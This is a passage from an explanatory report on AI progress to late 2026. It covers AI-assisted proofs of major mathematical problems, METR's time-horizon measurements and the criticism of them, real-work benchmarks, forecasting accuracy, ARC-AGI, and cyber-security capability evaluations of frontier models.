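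Sceptics also had evidence that success on contests asking only for a final answer greatly overstated models' ability to write proofs. In March 2025 Ivo Petrov and colleagues tested leading models on that year's US Mathematical Olympiad, shortly after the contest. Most of the models did well on final-answer contests, but when human judges marked their full proofs, nearly all earned less than 5% of the points. The gap closed much faster than this result suggested. Four months later, two models earned gold-medal scores with full proofs at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

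### Open problems, May to November 2026

By January 2026, people working with AI had solved some of the many open problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, according to Lean FRO, the organisation that develops Lean. Few people had ever worked on some of these problems. In May an OpenAI model disproved a better-known one, the unit distance conjecture. Erdős asked in 1946 how many pairs among n points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that the number can't grow much faster than n.

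In September OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the question is whether a smooth flow can develop infinite speeds. OpenAI's proof shows that it can, if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Its AI agents took 88 hours, according to Awan's *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics' Biggest Problems?* (2026).

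On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University released a proof, made with heavy use of AI, that this can happen without any outside force. The same day, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Anthropic's model Claude. The hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is about where a certain function equals zero, which determines how accurately mathematicians can estimate the number of primes up to a given size. In 2014, Armstrong and colleagues had used it as their example of a problem for which nobody could predict when a solution would come.

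These results answered several of the sceptics' points. Nobody had known that the problems were solvable with existing tools, and the expected answer to the unit distance problem was wrong. Length was no obstacle either. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that the Riemann proof has 17 million lines of Lean code and that, according to Alpöge, written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

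It is harder to tell whether the Riemann proof contains a new theory. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, wrote that on first analysis the proof appears to use the full power of the Langlands program, a large body of work connecting distant parts of mathematics. Alpöge says it also uses simple new ideas. Williams thinks the proof is still too long and rough to tell whether its ideas will help elsewhere. Either the AI helped create the new mathematics that experts expected, or the problem needed less of it than they thought. Either way, the expected need for new theory turned out to be a poor reason to predict a long wait.

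Selection bias is also a concern, because a company that tries many famous problems will announce the ones its models can solve. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky pointed out that this concern is much weaker for the Riemann hypothesis, because people had often named it in advance as a warning sign of dangerously capable AI.

### Human guidance and the choice of questions

*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length a letter in which Alpöge described his own part. He had seen how to combine two very different ideas in what he called a toy setting, where they gave a very simple proof of a known result related to the hypothesis. He guided Claude to the corresponding situation in the real problem, and from then on Claude "far outpaced" him. For example, Claude suggested that the argument, which chains together many copies of one construction,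 needs a chain of length √X to count primes up to X, or about 1,000 copies for primes up to a million. The letter's timeline of advances runs from 6 October to 16 November.

In this case, a toy problem was the first step toward solving the full one. This worked because Alpöge understood which features of the small problem had to carry over, whereas nobody had known this for Winograd's table of blocks. It is unclear how far Claude would have got without him.

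The Navier–Stokes work also started from a method developed by people, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa's way of building flows whose speeds become infinite. Tao (2026) explains that each round of the method adds small, rapid ripples to a flow, and the slower motion amplifies them exponentially until they dominate and the next round begins. Alpöge and Buckmaster had used AI to extend this method, and released their results hours before OpenAI's announcement. Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of their unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen.

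Other results needed far less help. On 6 October OpenAI published 722 papers by an unreleased model. Torres cites a count of 377 results, most of them from a single prompt. Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) reports that the model had worked on about 4,000 problems, so it made progress on roughly one in eleven. This is good evidence that AI can do research mathematics without an expert guiding it, but an expert and a model worked together to solve the hardest of the 2026 problems, the Riemann hypothesis.

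People also chose the questions, with Erdős, Riemann and the Clay Institute picking theirs long before. Mathematicians value such problems largely for what they learn while working on them. Five days before OpenAI's announcement, Tao (2026) warned that a mostly AI-generated answer to the Navier–Stokes problem might spoil it as a source of further advances. Engineers already simulate fluids well, so the answer itself would have little practical effect. The 2026 results don't show whether AI can pose a question that occupies mathematicians for decades, and it will take years to find out.

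### Forecasts and outcomes

Forecasters were too cautious at almost every stage.

| Forecast made | Forecasters | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Professional forecasters | Best MATH score of 12.7% in June 2022 | 50.3% |
| 2022 | AI specialists | 8.6% chance of Olympiad gold by July 2025 | Gold in July 2025 |
| 2022 | Superforecasters | 2.3% chance of the same | Gold in July 2025 |
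| 2026 | Superforecasters | 10% chance of another Clay problem falling in 2026 | Riemann hypothesis, November |
| November 2026 | Users of the website Metaculus | Riemann hypothesis proved in about 2035 | November 2026 |

Jacob Steinhardt, one of MATH's creators, commissioned the first forecast through a prize contest and reviewed it in *AI forecasting one year in* (2022). The forecasters had given almost no chance to a score above 20%. They were a little unlucky with the timing, because Google published Minerva's score on the day the forecast fell due. But even for 2025 they had predicted a score only just over 50%, which Steinhardt had thought surprisingly high. A second group, which he chose for its good track record and interest in AI, gave only about a one in four chance that the score would pass 50% by 2026.

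The Olympiad forecasts come from a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran with 169 specialists and *superforecasters*, people with unusually good prediction records. The institute's review, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, shows that the forecasters were too optimistic about some technologies. They expected clean hydrogen to become cheap and machines to remove carbon dioxide from the air much sooner than either happened. Steinhardt's forecasters also slightly overestimated progress in recognising images altered to fool a program.

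In the 1950s, Simon and Newell expected too much because they took a few successes as a sign of steady progress. The MATH forecasters made nearly the opposite mistake, expecting too little because of a low score. A model that scores 7% may lack many abilities or just one or two, and the score doesn't show which. For Minerva, further training on mathematical text supplied most of what was missing. A reader of Steinhardt's review suggested looking at how fast scores had risen on earlier benchmarks after their release. On one language test, scores had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year. Such increases would have been a better guide than the tiny gains from making GPT-2 larger.

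Forecasters learned from the surprise. In mid-2022 Steinhardt made his own one-year forecast for MATH, and the result was close to the middle of his range.

The Riemann forecasts were further off. In July 2026 the Metaculus forecast was still in the 2040s, and Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. Mowshowitz notes that many Metaculus users don't keep their forecasts up to date, so the real expectation in November was probably somewhat earlier than 2035, though nowhere near 2026. In the week after the proof, the odds on a betting market that P versus NP, the best-known problem in computer science, would be settled before 2028 rose from 5% to over 50%. The Riemann proof was evidence that old forecasts were too cautious, but it didn't show that P versus NP would be nearly as easy to settle. Mowshowitz thinks 5% was too low but the jump was an overreaction.

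### Proof checking as feedback

Progress in mathematics may have been unusually fast because computers can check proofs exactly. In Lean, an author writes definitions, a statement and a proof as code. A small program called the kernel accepts the proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. It doesn't matter whether a person or an AI wrote the steps, or whether anyone understands them.

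People still have to check that the statement says what they meant. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, gives a faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem:

if n ≥ 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ for all natural numbers a, b and c.

Lean counts zero as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean would accept it as a statement but reject any proof of it. Buzzard also found that 290 of OpenAI's October results came with Lean code, and that in about 38 of them the code didn't state the paper's main theorem.

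The Riemann proof had no such problem, because experts had already written and vetted its statement for Lean's standard library. The day after Alpöge released the proof, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct. Several independently written checkers had accepted the proof, which reduced the risk that a bug in one of them had hidden an error. One checker took less than 28 minutes, according to Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

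Human checking is far slower. In 2013 Harald Helfgott announced a proof that every odd number above 5 is the sum of three primes. The proof had some errors, and the corrected version grew to more than 500 pages. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that a formal check confirmed it in November 2026. By then, AI could also do much of the work of translating proofs into Lean. In September Anthropic's agents took 11 days to translate the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and two months later they could do it in 30 hours.

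Checking each step helps a model complete long proofs. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time will almost never complete a 1,000-step proof without error. If a checker detects every wrong step immediately, the model can retry that step, and the 1,000 steps take about 1,050 attempts. This calculation leaves out the difficulty of choosing steps that lead to a proof, because the checker tests only whether each step is correct.

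Exact checking also makes it possible to train a model on problems it hardly ever solves. If the model produces one correct proof in 1,000 attempts, a perfect checker picks out that proof for the model to learn from. A judge who wrongly accepts 1% of bad proofs would pass about ten bad proofs along with the good one, so training would mostly reward mistakes. Human judges would also need weeks to read 1,000 attempts at a hard problem.

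AlphaProof learned by using the program Lean to check its proofs. But the models that won Olympiad gold in 2025 wrote in English without a proof checker, so AI can produce good proofs without an exact check at every step. Yudkowsky expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to make AI very good at anything people can test conclusively, including improving AI. Williams thinks these methods may not extend far beyond abstract subjects like mathematics and coding, and that AI could solve the hardest problems in those subjects while still struggling to plan a wedding. These views are compatible because no program can check a wedding plan, and AI systems have generally done worse on work without automatic checks.

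## From benchmark scores to real work, 2019 to 2026

Most paid work can't be checked automatically the way a formal proof can. A client may take weeks to notice that a design is wrong, and two managers may disagree about whether a report is any good. Benchmarks mostly leave such work out because they need answers that a program can grade. The best-known attempt to connect scores with work comes from METR, a research non-profit that rates AI systems by how long people take to do the tasks the systems can complete.

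### How METR measures a time horizon

A *time horizon* is the length of task, measured in skilled human working time, that an AI agent completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. An agent here is a language model with tools that let it run programs and act over many steps. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

1. METR collects self-contained tasks in software, machine learning and cyber security, each with a result that a program can check.
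2. It pays skilled professionals to do most of the tasks as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Two successes in one hour and four hours count as two hours, the square root of 1 × 4.
3. An agent attempts each task six times.
4. METR fits a curve to the agent's successes and failures.
5. The horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve has the form

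ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = a − b × log₂(t)

where p is the chance of success and t is the human time. A more able agent has a higher a, and b determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. At p = 50% the left side is zero, so log₂(t) = a ÷ b. In an invented example, an agent has a horizon of one hour and b is 0.7. It should then succeed on 67% of half-hour tasks, 80% of 15-minute tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks.

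The horizon measures task difficulty, and agents usually finish much faster than people do. It also averages over very uneven results. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two and a quarter hours, but of the tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded on a third, always failed on a third and had mixed results on the rest.

METR also publishes horizons for 80% success, but these are less informative than they look. The curve has only two parameters, so it can't fit easy and hard tasks separately. An agent that gets better at very hard tasks can therefore end up with a lower 80% horizon (METR, 2026).

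### Extending the trend from February 2025

METR published its first results in March 2025. The horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released that February, had reached about 50 minutes. Anyone could extend the trend:

forecast = 50 minutes × 2^(months elapsed ÷ doubling time)

November 2026 was 21 months later, so a seven-month doubling time implies three doublings, to about seven hours. Recent models seemed to be improving faster than this, though, and the estimate depends heavily on the choice of period.

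| Doubling time | Models used | Forecast for February 2026 | Forecast for November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | since 2019 | 2.7 hours | 7 hours |
| 4.3 months | since 2023, revised tasks | 5.8 hours | 25 hours |
| 3.6 months | since 2024, original tasks | 8.4 hours | 47 hours |

Only the first row is a forecast from early 2025. METR calculated the other two rates about a year later, using models released in the meantime.

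Progress exceeded the forecasts in all three rows within a year. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Even the lower bound is nearly twice the seven-month forecast.

The time horizon in November is known less exactly, but seven hours was clearly far too low. METR had warned since May that its tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. It then added tasks that would take people far longer, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues presented the new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities were still growing exponentially.

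*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) cites an indirect estimate for September that gives the best models an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. The estimate is converted from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmarks into one scale. With the slope in the invented example, the 50% horizon would be four times as long, or more than 100 hours. So even 47 hours may have been too low, but the conversion assumes that the relation between the index and METR's tasks still holds well beyond the range where anyone has tested it.

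### What survives the criticism

The most obvious problem is *saturation*, when scores are so close to a benchmark's maximum that it no longer separates better systems from worse ones. By early 2026 METR's suite had 228 tasks, but only 31 would take people eight hours or more. METR had timed people on just five of those, and the times for the rest were estimates. Cotra counts 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least once.

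With so few hard tasks, small decisions about method can change the estimates a lot. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that correcting one mistake in the curve fitting cut time horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20%. Changing the task set, which grew from 170 tasks to 228, had a larger effect. It lowered METR's estimate for one version of GPT-4 by 57% and raised its estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, which shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131.

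A more basic objection concerns *construct validity*, or how well a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. METR's curve assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for an AI by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) replaced this straight-line relation with a flexible one that all the models shared. Human time predicted difficulty well overall, but the relation was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Extending the horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

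GPT-4 had a horizon of about four minutes in 2023, so part of the rapid growth over the next two years probably came from crossing this easy stretch. But that can't explain the later growth. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.6, the horizon rose from under an hour to about 12 hours, doubling more than three times in a year. Nguyen and Fithian found the relation close to a straight line over that range, and they don't dispute that growth has been exponential.

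The estimates of how long tasks take people are uncertain too. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler, a contributor to the forum LessWrong, reran the analysis to account for failed attempts, tasks with few attempts, and tasks that nobody had completed. Counting the failed attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the differences between the people METR timed would raise or lower horizons by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

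The trend is more reliable than the levels because multiplying every horizon by the same number doesn't change the growth rate. Such an error also has a limited effect on forecasts. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, which shifts the date of any milestone by about eight months if horizons double every seven months, and by just over four months if they double every 3.6 months. The trend could still be biased if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, because the times for those tasks would then be too short compared with the times for easy tasks. ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to check this.

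The steady trend so far is also consistent with a wide range of futures. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits four plausible curves to the data about equally well, and the curves soon diverge. A critic on the news site Transformer rejects METR's argument that similar trends on other benchmarks confirm the result. The critic says many of those benchmarks also rely on guessed human times and unrealistic tasks, and AI companies tune their models for all of them, so the same errors could affect every trend.

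### Developers, maintainers and paying clients

In 2025 METR tested whether AI tools sped up real work. Joel Becker and colleagues recruited 16 experienced programmers, who listed 246 tasks on large open-source projects they had worked on for about five years on average. Becker's team randomly chose the tasks on which the programmers could use AI. The programmers expected AI to save them 24% of their time and afterwards thought it had saved 20%, but they took 19% longer on tasks where they could use it.

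The tools ran models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a horizon of about an hour on METR's chart. One reason the large time savings that horizon might suggest didn't appear is that METR bases it on how long tasks take people who are new to the code. In METR's first paper, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the regular maintainers to fix problems in METR's own software. By that ratio, a task that takes a contractor two hours would take a maintainer about 7 to 24 minutes.

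METR repeated the trial with newer tools and reported in February 2026 that returning participants took about 18% less time with AI and new ones about 4% less, though neither result clearly showed an effect. By then many programmers refused to work without AI, or withheld from the trial the tasks they least wanted to do without it. This probably led the trial to underestimate the time saved, and METR decided it needed a different design.

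METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that avoids this problem because everyone gets an AI. Participants were randomly assigned either Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5 and had eight hours to make a training program run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times. But the pilot used a single task with an exact score, the kind of task that suits AI best.

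Automatic scoring accounts for some of the gap between benchmarks and real work. In August 2025 METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 jobs from the same open-source projects. Its code passed the automatic tests 38% of the time, but none of it was ready to use. Some lacked documentation or tests, and some was hard to read. METR later asked maintainers to review solutions that had passed SWE-bench, a popular benchmark of real software problems. The maintainers rejected about half, for reasons including poor code quality and breaking the project's conventions, according to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026).

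An engineer reviewing METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, argues that the most important question about a month-long job is whether the result can be checked automatically. The engineer expects models to complete such jobs half the time within five years if it can, but thinks the paper's chart offers much less guidance if it can't. The human reviews support this distinction, but they don't show that AI makes no progress on work without automatic checks.

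The Remote Labor Index is the best evidence that progress on benchmarks carries over to real work. Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025 with 240 projects that freelancers had completed for real clients, including animations, architectural plans and video games. The median project had taken about 11 hours. Human judges decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least as good as the freelancer's. At launch, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for two leading models from earlier in the year.

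Like the first scores on MATH, the 2.5% result didn't show how close the models were to succeeding. A sceptic in October 2025 could reasonably have taken it as proof that benchmark scores had little to do with paid work. The index does leave out jobs that need discussion with the client or a team, and jobs inside an organisation remain harder. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from the ordinary work of Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

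### AI doing AI research

AI research is the most closely watched kind of real work, because a system that speeds it up could lead to every other AI capability sooner. In November 2026 OpenAI published unusually direct figures in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*. In October its agents completed, without help, an estimated 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success rates varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

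These figures put OpenAI's 50% horizon on real work at roughly two or three hours, far below the benchmark trend. Naam makes the comparison at 80% success, where the gap is largest. Horizons converted from the Epoch index are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure for the same models, and 41 times as long as a similar figure from Google. If the 26.7-hour figure for the best models is right, the internal 80% horizons were about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolated, and concludes that the famous charts are badly misleading.

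Part of the gap may come from tasks that no agent could complete, perhaps because the instructions are unclear or the agent lacks access to a file. If 15% of the tasks are like this, an agent must succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. With the slope in the earlier example, that cuts its 80% horizon from a quarter of its 50% horizon to a sixteenth. This would explain a fourfold gap, but not a 33-fold one. The tasks also change, since researchers who trust an agent more will give it harder work. Naam is right about the levels, but OpenAI's success rate doubled in seven months, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that benchmark progress doesn't reach real research.

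METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) relied on internal information, and Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises the assessment as finding that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution to research probably accounted for most of the increase. RSI, or recursive self-improvement, means AI systems building better AI systems with less and less human help.

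The finding is important if true, but outsiders can't check much of it. The estimate also depends partly on the Epoch index, so it measures faster progress on benchmarks more directly than faster progress on real work. METR (2026) separately evaluated Claude Mythos 5.2. Based on what METR knew in September, it judged the model a substantial step up on verifiable tasks but unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research.

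METR's November update also included tasks that require judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs. According to Newsroom America's summary of an article in *MIT Technology Review*, the staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Choosing what is worth testing is a large part of research, and no program can check that choice. But a score of zero on a handful of new tasks predicts next year's results as poorly as the 2.5% score on the Remote Labor Index did.

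### ARC-AGI as a toy domain

ARC-AGI is the clearest present-day example of a toy domain. François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, introduced the first version in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of small grids of coloured squares. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The rule might be to fill in every enclosed shape or to continue a pattern. Chollet argued that a high score on a familiar task mostly reflects practice or built-in knowledge, so a test of intelligence should measure how efficiently someone learns a new task. The puzzles are meant to need only basic ideas such as counting, symmetry and objects.

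| Version | Introduced | Early AI score | Later AI score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1: grid puzzles | 2019 | 20% in 2020 | 87.5% in December 2024 |
| ARC-AGI-2: harder grid puzzles | March 2025 | 3% in May 2025 | 95.8% in November 2026 |
| ARC-AGI-3: games without instructions | March 2026 | under 1% in March 2026 | 79% in November 2026 |

The first version of the test lasted five years and the third about eight months. OpenAI's o3 achieved the 2024 score with a preview version that used an enormous amount of computing. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), by Chollet and colleagues, reports the 3% score for the version of o3 that OpenAI later released. ARC Prize, the foundation that now runs the tests, verified the latest scores. On the third version, Claude Fable 5.2 reached 79% with the standard setup, while OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with that setup and 100% with one adapted to OpenAI's models.

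The puzzles were easier to solve by unintended means than Chollet had hoped. The winner of a 2020 contest solved 20% of the hidden puzzles by trying combinations of hand-written operations on the grids, and the contestants' programs together solved about half. This was another toy test that a search could pass without much understanding.

Gains on ARC-AGI have mostly coincided with gains elsewhere. When OpenAI announced o3's score in December 2024, it also reported jumps on FrontierMath and on SWE-bench, where the best result rose from 55% to about 72%. All three came from using reinforcement learning to train a model to reason at length before it answers. The ARC result correctly suggested that this method was general, as the following year brought Olympiad gold medals and a fivefold increase in time horizons. The programming score was equally good evidence of that.

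Low ARC-AGI scores were a poor guide to what models could do on other tasks. GPT-4o scored about 5% on the first version in 2024, when millions of people were already using it for writing and programming. In March 2026 the best models scored under 1% on the third version, a month after Opus 4.6 had completed software tasks that take people more than a day. The puzzles were easy for people, so low scores did show that models lacked some human abilities. They didn't show how long models would lack those abilities or how much useful work they could do without them.

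### How forecasters have done

Forecasters have tended to predict benchmark results better than their consequences, though the direction of their errors has changed. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) reviewed 69 questions that Open Philanthropy commissioned from Metaculus in 2019. The forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. These errors cancelled out, so a single average would have hidden them. The forecasts were only slightly better than chance and much less accurate than is usual for Metaculus.

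Prieto doubts that the other measures reveal much about AI's real effects. The computing questions included one about a ranking of supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations, and the number of papers in a six-month period depends partly on conference deadlines.

By 2025, forecasts of benchmark scores had improved a lot. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the median forecasts of 421 people, most of them early in AI careers, with the results at the end of the year.

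| Benchmark | Best score at the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Cybench (cyber security) | 35% | 62% | 82% |

They were much further off on revenue, expecting OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined $16 billion a year when the result was $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from an outdated starting figure in the survey, but tripling the correct one would still have given only about $19 billion. They overestimated public concern, expecting 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem when only about 0.6% did. The revenue result shows that real effects don't always lag behind what benchmark scores lead people to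 expect.

Forecasts of time horizons have been both too high and too low within a few months. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) wrote in August 2025 that he had thought horizons might reach eight hours by then. They were a little over two hours, and he concluded that progress was only somewhat faster than before. Six months later Opus 4.6 had passed eight hours. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* found that revenue was slightly ahead of the project's AI 2027 scenario and the speedup of AI research was behind it. By November 2026 Mowshowitz put the research speedup several months ahead of the same scenario.

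Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the 2025 survey and now works at METR, had one of the better forecasting records. In January 2026 the longest measured horizon was about five hours, and the long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. She set her median higher, at 24 hours, because recent growth seemed faster, and gave an 80% chance that the figure would be under about 40. Within weeks, Opus 4.6 had reached half her median. In March she called her forecast much too conservative and guessed that horizons would pass 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could still measure them.

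Cotra also questioned whether the measure makes sense at that length. Teams routinely split a month-long project into parts, which they can't usefully do with the debugging of one small error. If long projects are mostly collections of shorter ones, agents that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might be able to keep making progress on a project of any size, with some of them managing the others. She thinks this probably won't fully work, because dividing a six-month project into parts that need no wider understanding might take a person two months.

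## Tests of dangerous capabilities in cyber security and biology, 2022 to 2026

A *dangerous capability* is an ability that could cause large-scale harm if someone misused it or lost control of it. Testers look for these abilities using small, harmless tasks, because it would be irresponsible to let a model attack a hospital's computers or help a stranger make a dangerous virus. Governments and AI companies rely on the results when they decide what is safe to release. In cyber security, success on these tasks has been a good early sign of real ability, though that ability arrived sooner than the trend in scores suggested. In biology, a model outscored most expert virologists on a written test in early 2025, but in a laboratory trial that summer, beginners with access to such models were no more likely to finish the work than beginners without it.

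Many of these tests look for *precursors*, simpler abilities that should appear before the dangerous one. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) describes two ways this can fail. The dangerous ability may follow its precursor before the next scheduled test, or both may appear together because they share a cause. In either case, the warning may come too late for people to act on it.

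### Capture-the-flag exercises and simulated networks

In a *capture-the-flag* exercise, testers hide a short piece of text, the flag, in a computer system that has a deliberate weakness. The contestant must find and exploit the weakness to read the flag. Security specialists have long used these exercises for contests and training. The exercises are also suitable for testing AI models, because a program can check the flag immediately and no real system is at risk.

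*Cybench* (2024) collected 40 such tasks from four competitions and recorded the fastest human team's time on each, which ranged up to almost 25 hours. Without hints, the best models solved none of the tasks that had taken people more than 11 minutes, but most attempts at the shorter tasks succeeded. Human time was therefore a good guide to difficulty.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has run its own exercises since 2023. It also built *cyber ranges*, simulated networks in which a model starts with access to one part and has to reach a goal. A capture-the-flag task usually tests one skill, while a real attack links dozens of steps across many machines. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a company's network and has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Another, Cooling Tower, includes industrial equipment.

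| Date | Exercise | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Cybench | tasks that took people up to 11 minutes |
| Before April 2025 | AISI's expert-level tasks | none completed |
| End of 2025 | Cybench | 82% |
| April 2026 | AISI's expert-level tasks | 73% |
| April 2026 | The Last Ones | completed in 3 of 10 attempts |
| May 2026 | The Last Ones | completed in 6 of 10 attempts |
| May 2026 | Cooling Tower | completed in 3 of 10 attempts |

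Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview achieved all the 2026 results in the table. AISI later measured similar performance from OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which scored 71.4% on expert-level tasks compared with 68.6% for Mythos Preview, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

Every model before Mythos Preview scored zero on completed attacks against the simulated company network, so counting completed attacks would have given no warning of its success. Counting steps was more informative. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview completed 22 of the 32 steps on average, and Claude Opus 4.6, released two months earlier, completed 16. Over so many steps, small gains in reliability also greatly increase the chance of completing the attack. If the steps were independent and equally hard, a model that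 got each one right 96.3% of the time would finish three attempts in ten, and a model that got each one right 98.4% of the time would finish six.

AISI also estimates time horizons for its exercises, at 80% success. In November 2025 it estimated that the best models' horizon was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, had a horizon of 16 minutes. Reaching eight hours would take almost five doublings, or 39 months at the slower rate and 23 at the faster one. Mythos Preview appeared about six months after Sonnet 4.5 and succeeded on every attempt at all six of AISI's tasks that take people eight hours or more.

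This comparison probably overstates the error, because Sonnet 4.5 may not have been the best model at hacking at the time, and AISI had timed people on only a few of those six tasks. But a forecaster who had a good benchmark and a measured trend, and was predicting two months ahead, would still have underestimated what AI could do.

The Cooling Tower range shows how quickly a test result can go out of date. In April, Mythos Preview failed to complete the range, getting stuck in the range's office computers before reaching the industrial part. Within weeks, a newer version of the same model completed it. Anyone who tests only new releases could miss a change like this.

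The ranges are easier than real networks in some ways. They have no defenders watching for intruders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI couldn't tell whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended organisation. But the results may understate what the model can do, because AISI limited each attempt to 100 million tokens and scores were still rising at that limit.

### Mythos Preview outside the exercises

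Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but gave access only to selected organisations, mostly large technology companies. According to IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, this programme, Project Glasswing, was meant to reduce the risks of broad access. Anthropic said the model had found thousands of software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. By early May the White House was considering rules for the release of new models.

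Within weeks, many security specialists thought the alarm was excessive, according to Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026). Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reported that early users still had to direct the models and check their results. But the quiet first month is weak evidence about what the model could do, because few attackers could use it and the organisations with access were busy fixing their software. GPT-5.5 gave the sceptics a better argument, since it scored similarly to Mythos on many tests and its launch caused no disaster.

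Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) distinguished finding flaws in software from exploiting flaws already found, two abilities that much of the argument had mixed together. For exploitation, Epoch combined about 15 benchmarks into one index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months. That trend would have reached the same level in about November. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. The earlier disagreement arose partly because some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview, which was much closer to GPT-5.5, and because benchmarks such as Cybench were too close to saturated to distinguish the two models.

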